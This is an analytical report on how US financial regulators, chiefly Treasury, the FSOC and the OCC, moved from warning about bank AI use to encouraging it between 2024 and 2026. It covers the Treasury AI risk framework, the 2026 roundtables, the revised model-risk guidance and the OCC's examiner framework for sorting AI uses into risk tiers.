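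The third recommendation applies to the OCC as a financial regulator but does not name it. Respondents had asked whether following the NIST framework would satisfy supervisors, and Treasury suggested that regulators could update their guidance to explain how the framework fits in. The legal limits on the Secretary's control of the OCC do not mention guidance, so Treasury could perhaps have directed the agency to make this change, but it only encouraged regulators to do so and set no deadline. The report also came out in the last weeks of the Biden administration, so the officials who wrote it had little time to follow up.

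In two other passages, Jensen and Laxton mention the OCC among the agencies that offer guidance relevant to AI and cite a 2018 statement it issued with FinCEN and other regulators. The statement acknowledged that firms were experimenting with AI to detect money laundering and described how regulators would treat pilot programs.

### What became of the proposals

Two proposals from Treasury's March 2024 report produced results in February 2026. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced a shared AI Lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, adapted from NIST's. Treasury presented them as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, although Biden's order had required the report that proposed them.

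The AI Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between FBIIC and FSSCC, developed the two documents. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* credited federal and state regulators as a group and did not name the OCC.

The framework has 230 control objectives, such as keeping a central inventory of AI systems and being able to shut them down. A questionnaire helps each firm gauge how far it has adopted AI and skip controls it does not yet need. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the lexicon as optional and not legally binding. The framework is not binding either, but the law firm ZwillGen, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), expected both to become important references in examinations. If so, OCC examiners could give the framework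 practical force without the OCC adopting it. The consultancy KPMG lists the 2011 model risk guidance among the framework's references, so some of the OCC's earlier advice carried over into it.

ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reports that four more resources had come out by late March 2026. Two cover attacks on identity checks, one covers explainability and one covers fraud. The explainability paper suggests steps that firms can take and calls for further work with regulators and suppliers. The fraud paper covers types of attack, staff and customer education, and responses to faked audio and video. None of the six resources provides shared fraud data, so they do not give small banks the additional cases they need to train their own models.

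## From warning about AI to encouraging its use, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required Treasury's March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity, and replaced it with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". After two years of describing the risks of banks using AI, the Council and Treasury began asking what was stopping banks from using it more.

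### The Council's 2025 annual report

The Council unanimously approved its 2025 annual report on December 11, 2025. Comptroller Jonathan Gould attended the meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later testified on the report to the Senate Banking Committee. His testimony, *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, lists four priorities: the Treasury securities market, cybersecurity, modernizing regulation, and AI.

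In 2023 the Council had listed AI among 14 vulnerabilities and recommended monitoring it. Bessent told the senators that the Council was now "prioritizing the responsible use of artificial intelligence to strengthen financial stability". Monitoring was still part of the plan, but it came second. When he described the AI priority, he did not mention the failures that the Council had described in 2023, such as opaque lending models and convincing errors, though a short statement to a committee would probably omit them anyway.

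Bessent dropped the long list because earlier reports had treated nearly every major market and financial sector as a vulnerability. The new structure was a way of "tuning out the white noise". His criticism of the 2023 report was fair, since it covered AI only briefly. But a shorter list doesn't solve that problem by itself, and Bessent mentioned no plan to find out which AI models banks depend on.

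He also wanted the Council to encourage private firms to reduce risks before it recommended new regulation, and to support its members in cutting rules that hold back lending and innovation. He argued that too much regulation can cause economic stagnation, which itself threatens stability. He cited the bank failures of 2023, arguing that regulators had been preoccupied with climate risk, reputation and bank governance and had missed the dangers that mattered. Rohit Chopra had drawn the opposite lesson, that regulators had left legal powers unused. AI did not cause those failures, so they don't show how strictly regulators should treat AI.

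At the December meeting, Treasury staff briefed the Council on the plans of its AI Working Group. A group of the same name had spent 2024 identifying risks. By April 2026, Treasury was describing the working group's task as both exploring how AI could make the financial system more resilient and monitoring the risks of adoption.

### The AI Innovation Series

Bessent announced a set of roundtables at the same meeting, according to U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. The Council's office at Treasury and the department's AI Transformation Office held four between March 4 and May 19, 2026. Banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms and regulators took part. Treasury's summaries attribute most views to "participants" without names or numbers, so a request from one firm may look the same as a request from all of them.

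Participants most often asked for principles rather than detailed rules, and for supervision that depends on how each AI system is used. U.S. Treasury reported that at the first roundtable, on strategy and governance, some also wanted a culture change, with examiners encouraging innovation rather than merely accepting it. By the fourth roundtable, some were asking supervisors to count a bank's effective use of AI in its favor when judging its risks. Participants also thought expectations for AI should be no stricter than those for people doing the same work.

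At the April 7 roundtable, participants said that traditional model validation works poorly for generative AI. They also had trouble keeping a person involved in each decision when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps. In response, firms were limiting what a system may do, testing it against imagined scenarios and monitoring it in real time. Some used AI agents to do the monitoring.

Several firms also complained on April 27 that suppliers may add AI to their products without telling the bank, according to the U.S. Treasury. The firms had little control over risks from the suppliers' own suppliers. Treasury had advised banks in March 2024 to ask whether a supplier would notify them of changes, but a bank with little bargaining power may not get a useful answer.

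The readouts do not mention discrimination in lending, or the danger that many firms will make the same decision because they use the same model. Both were prominent topics at the Council's 2024 conference, where a fair housing advocate and a critical law professor spoke. Treasury's attendee lists for the 2026 roundtables include no consumer or civil rights groups, which may partly explain the difference.

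Treasury expected the discussions to inform policy recommendations from the Council and the AI Transformation Office. According to U.S. Treasury, the Council heard about the roundtables and the AI Working Group on July 15, and staff presented plans for the 2026 annual report. The published account of that meeting mentions no recommendations. The Council met again on September 29. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) has no separate item on AI, although the quarterly review of financial stability included technological innovation. The Council approved its last three annual reports in December, so the 2026 report is a likely place for any recommendations.

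### Slow adoption as a risk to stability

Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the Council's office, made the broadest case for the new policy in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). She argued that rules from a different era can make financial firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk". Participants at the first roundtable had argued much the same in March.

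The OCC had made a more modest claim in December 2025, when its regular risk report warned that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). Skinner's claim needs more support because it is about the whole system rather than individual banks, and a bank can do badly for years without endangering any other.

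Skinner's argument is strongest for security. The OCC's next risk report, in May 2026, found that AI was making attacks on financial institutions faster, larger and more sophisticated, and easier for people with little skill. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) reports that the agency also saw uses for AI in defense. If attackers can search a bank's systems for flaws in minutes while its staff still review every alert by hand, the attackers have a large advantage. A successful attack on a big bank could stop it from making payments that other banks are counting on, so one bank's slowness could harm the financial system.

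The argument is much weaker for ordinary productivity. A bank that still writes its credit memos by hand may have higher costs and lose customers to competitors, but that is normal competition. Uneven adoption may even help stability, because banks that judge borrowers in different ways are less prone to the herding that the Council described in 2024. In the statement, Skinner does not weigh this benefit against the harm of delay.

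Skinner also needs to show that regulation is what holds banks back. Participants at the fourth roundtable mentioned uncertainty about how regulators treat AI tools for cybersecurity, but the readouts give no example of a bank abandoning a defensive tool because of a rule. Cost and shortages of data and skilled staff could also explain slow adoption, particularly at small banks.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, saw the growing threat as a reason for stronger supervision. By late October 2026 she had asked the banking regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). One of the main changes was the August rule from the OCC and the FDIC, which also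 limits how far back examiners can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A month later Gould announced a cap on the number of days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

Warren and Skinner could both be partly right. Banks may need to adopt defensive AI faster, and examiners may need the time and authority to check that it works. The case for adoption is not by itself a reason to reduce supervision.

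### Model-risk guidance that leaves out generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models, including those they buy from suppliers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They said that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

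The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Another, practical reason is that the guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", which are relatively easy to check. If a credit model predicts that 3 percent of borrowers will default and 6 percent do, the bank knows that something is wrong. A chatbot produces paragraphs, may word them differently each time, and can change when its supplier updates it.

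The exclusion weakened Janet Yellen's 2024 argument that existing guidance gave regulators a starting point on AI. After April 2026, the third-party guidance still applied to a bank's generative AI, but the model-risk guidance did not. The model-risk guidance still covered older machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications. The timing was also awkward for Treasury, whose voluntary AI framework for financial firms had cited the 2011 guidance when it came out in February.

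An opinion piece in American Banker supported removing guidance that did not fit large language models, but objected to removing it without a replacement, which it said was where the risk lay. The piece noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, regardless of its label. Banks had good reason to treat it as more than advice, and they might wonder what examiners would now ask for instead.

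The agencies promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Gould repeated at the fourth roundtable, in May, that the new guidance was not meant for such systems. He also thought it was important for supervision to evolve with the technology, according to the U.S. Treasury.

### The framework for examiners

Nearly seven months after the exclusion, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4, giving its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 introduced for AI in general, so the framework applies to everyday tools like chatbots. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

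The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) divides it into sixteen components under six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
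| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, supplier risk, internal audit |

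Examiners should consider how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as credit losses or breaches of consumer law, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. At community banks, they should adjust their work to the bank's size and complexity.

The OCC emphasized that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. It does not expect them to use the document to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework shows what examiners may consider. A bank preparing for an examination would be unwise to ignore that, even though the OCC cannot fault a bank merely for departing from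 the framework.

### Sorting a summarizer and a payments agent

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much the system acts in place of a person) and the degree of human oversight. The sophistication of the technology matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

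Suppose a bank has two AI systems. A large language model summarizes loan files for credit officers, and a much simpler agent pays suppliers' invoices.

If the summarizer leaves out a borrower's missed payments, an officer could make a bad loan, but she can still find the omission by opening the file. The payments agent can do damage before anyone checks. If it pays 400 invoices an hour at an average of $5,000 each, and a fault sends the money to the wrong accounts for half an hour, the bank has misdirected $1 million and may be unable to recover some of it.

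**Transfer of agency.** The summarizer provides information and leaves the decision to the officer. The bank has authorized the agent to move money itself.

The officer reads each summary before using it, a form of human oversight called "human-in-the-loop". Staff watch the agent's payments on a screen and can stop the agent, which is called "human-on-the-loop". This is weaker because staff can intervene only after noticing a problem, and the agent may have made many payments by then.

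The agent belongs in a higher tier on all three counts, although it is the simpler technology. The bank could reduce the agent's risk by limiting the size of payments, requiring a person to approve new recipients, or testing how quickly staff can shut it down. The summarizer could also become riskier without any change to its software. If busy officers stop opening the files and decide from the summaries alone, the system is in effect helping to make credit decisions, with little real human review. An examiner would need to watch how people use the tool as well as read the bank's description of it.

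Finding a weakness is easier than requiring the bank to fix it. If an examiner discovers that nobody has tested the payments agent's shutdown procedure, the examiner can demand a fix only if the weakness could reasonably cause material financial harm or the bank has broken a law. That standard comes from the August rule, which took effect two days before the framework came out. At a bank with $10 billion in assets, a possible loss of $1 million may not be enough. The examiner would have to show that a much larger loss could reasonably follow, or settle for a supervisory observation.

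### The executive order and the Council

The OCC cites Executive Order 14434 in the framework's executive summary for the definition of super intelligence and for its support for "reasonable adoption" of the technology. The summary does not mention the Council, its AI Working Group or the roundtables, but the framework resembles what roundtable participants had asked for, including supervision based on the particular use of AI and a shared vocabulary for agents. Gould gave the keynote at the last roundtable, so some influence is plausible. The similarity does not prove it, because banks had been making similar requests since at least 2024.

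Shared goals could also explain why the OCC and the administration reached the same position. In *One Year Accomplishments*, a July 2026 speech marking his first year in office, Gould (2026) credited President Trump's leadership and Bessent's continued support. He called economic growth the administration's "North Star" and invoked "Parallel Prosperity", Bessent's phrase for growth that benefits both Wall Street and Main Street. The law still prevents the Secretary from delaying an OCC rule, but that limit matters little when the Comptroller agrees with him, and neither the model-risk guidance nor the examiner framework is a binding regulation.
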